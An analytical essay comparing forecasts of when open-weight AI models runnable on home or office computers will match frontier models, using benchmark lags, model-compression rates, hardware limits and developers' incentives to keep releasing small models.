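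The blogger solresol, who admits to being "demonstrably terrible at forecasting", predicts that office workers will have the equivalent of Fable 5 on their desktops in the autumn of 2029. The forecast adds up three delays: large open models catch up with the frontier after 4 to 8 months, consumer graphics cards can run equivalent models 10 to 20 months later, and ordinary office computers can do so a year after that.

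| Forecaster | Ability to match | Hardware | Date | Months after the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | One RTX 5090 | Late 2027 | About 18 |
| Jin | Claude Fable 5 | Gaming PC | End of 2027 | 18 |
| r/LocalLLaMA | Frontier of June 2026 | Personal machine | July 2028 | 25 |
| Pateder | Claude Fable 5 | 16 GB of memory | Early 2029 | 31 to 33 |
| solresol | Claude Fable 5 | Office desktop | Autumn 2029 | 39 to 41 |

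All of these waits are much longer than the six to nine months estimated from benchmarks for December 2026. If that lag continued, a home-runnable model would match Fable 5 between December 2026 and March 2027. Osman's forecast implies a longer lag behind the frontier than the 18 months in the table. CAISI, the US government's testing center, rated GLM-5.2 as about equal to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, so a home model that matched GLM-5.2 in late 2027 would be two years behind.

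### How history can give both 7 months and 25

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, shows where the difference comes from. The first four rows use Epoch AI's data and count only models small enough for a 24 GB card. The last row comes from Tunguz.

| Test | Model that matched GPT-4o | Machine | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Phi 4, 15 billion parameters | Gaming card | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Gaming card | 8 months |
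| Intelligence Index | R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | Gaming card | 8 months |
| LM Arena | Gemma 3 27B | Gaming card | 10 months |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Gemma 4 E4B | Phone | 23 months |

Anyone who averages over phones will get a much longer lag than Epoch AI, which looked only at the best gaming cards.

To support a long lag, solresol notes that Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, is certainly better than GPT-4o. That shows the lag was at most 23 months, but small models had already matched GPT-4o on all four of Epoch AI's measures by March 2025. Adding up stages also overstates the lag if developers work on large and small models at the same time, as Alibaba does.

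A stricter definition of "comparable" is a better reason to estimate a longer lag. solresol expects gaming PCs to get frontier models' features first and their dependability "rather later". Someone replacing Fable 5 needs a model that knows as much and fails as rarely, and a small model can match its total score without doing either. In factual recall, Qwen3.8 27B is still far behind Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. Under this stricter definition, a lag of 25 months is quite plausible.

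### Testing the forecasts

The waiting-time formula can show whether the predicted dates are consistent with past progress. Anthropic has not published the size of Fable 5, so the table substitutes Kimi K3, which scored three points lower on the August index. The table assumes that 32 GB of memory can hold 40 billion parameters and 16 GB can hold 20 billion.

The slower pace comes from Osman's own example. Qwen3.6 27B arrived 21 months after Llama 3.1 405B with a fifteenth of the parameters, which works out to one halving every 5.4 months.

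| Model to match | Memory | Reduction needed | At 3.5 months per halving | At 5.4 months per halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 GB | 19-fold | September 2027 | May 2028 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 GB | 70-fold | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 GB | 140-fold | August 2028 | September 2029 |

Osman's forecast of late 2027 and Pateder's of early 2029 both fall between the dates implied by the two paces. Halving the memory lengthens the wait by only about four to five months, the time one halving takes, so differences in hardware explain little of the disagreement among the forecasters.

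Jin's date is too early for a model that fits entirely on the graphics card. The date is possible if the PC can run a 284-billion-parameter model, as in his example, because Kimi K3 would then have to shrink only tenfold. But a model that size takes up about 150 GB at 4 bits, so most of it has to be stored in ordinary memory, which has become very expensive.

None of these calculations rests on much data. Osman also says he predicted in December 2025 that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on one workstation card. He says this came true by March 2026, but he names no test. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* draws its curve through five points, and most of the rise came in two jumps, in August 2025 and April 2026. It projects a score of about 75 by May 2027, but its own doubling time of 10.7 months would give 102, which is above the index's maximum of 100.

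When scores on a test approach the maximum, an old frontier model also becomes easy to match. On the August version of the Intelligence Index, Qwen3.8 27B was already within one point of GLM-5.2. By that measure, Osman's forecast had almost come true more than a year early. Artificial Analysis then replaced the index with a harder one, which cut Qwen's score by more than half. Unless a forecaster names the test in advance, two people could look at the same model in 2027 and disagree about whether the forecast was right.

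Even a correct forecast would be little help in estimating how far home models will trail the frontier. If a gaming PC matches Fable 5 in July 2028, its owner will have the equivalent of the best public model of June 2026, but frontier models will have had another two years to improve. The date when home models reach a given level matters more for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as building a certain kind of cyberattack. If attackers use home models against defenders with frontier ones, the remaining distance matters more.

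### Whether developers will keep releasing small models

These projections all assume that someone will keep publishing strong small models. So far, several companies have reasons to do so. In August 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Open Magazine's *Meta Just Put a 30B AI Model on Your Laptop* (2026) reports that Meta compressed it to less than 20 GB to run on machines with 24 or 32 GB of memory. Meta wants it to power "always-on" agents that manage schedules, draft messages and organize files on people's own devices. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay alongside the release, arguing for a more open AI ecosystem.

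Alibaba has the longest record of releasing models of about 30 billion parameters, generation after generation, from Qwen2.5 in 2024 to Qwen4 in late 2026. It also sells access to models of this size, such as Qwen 3.5 Flash, through its own servers. Small models are cheap to serve, so a company would have reason to train them even if nobody ran them at home. Nvidia, which released a model designed for a 24 GB card, profits when people buy the card.

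These incentives give companies a clearer reason to train small models than to give them away. A company that earns money from hosting a model could keep its weights private, and Meta's strategy could change if agents on people's devices don't catch on. Lambert thinks competition will push many small and mid-sized developers toward niches or other business plans, because only the most successful open models find users. Osman argues that open models will last only if businesses that now pay for cloud subscriptions help fund them.

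Home users don't currently depend on one company. Inkling 2 Mini, from Thinking Machines, ties with Alibaba's Qwen4 35B A3B for first place among models that can run at home, so the lag in December 2026 would not have been longer if Alibaba had kept Qwen4 private. If every developer stopped publishing small models, people could still use and adapt the ones they had, but the lag would grow by about a month every month.
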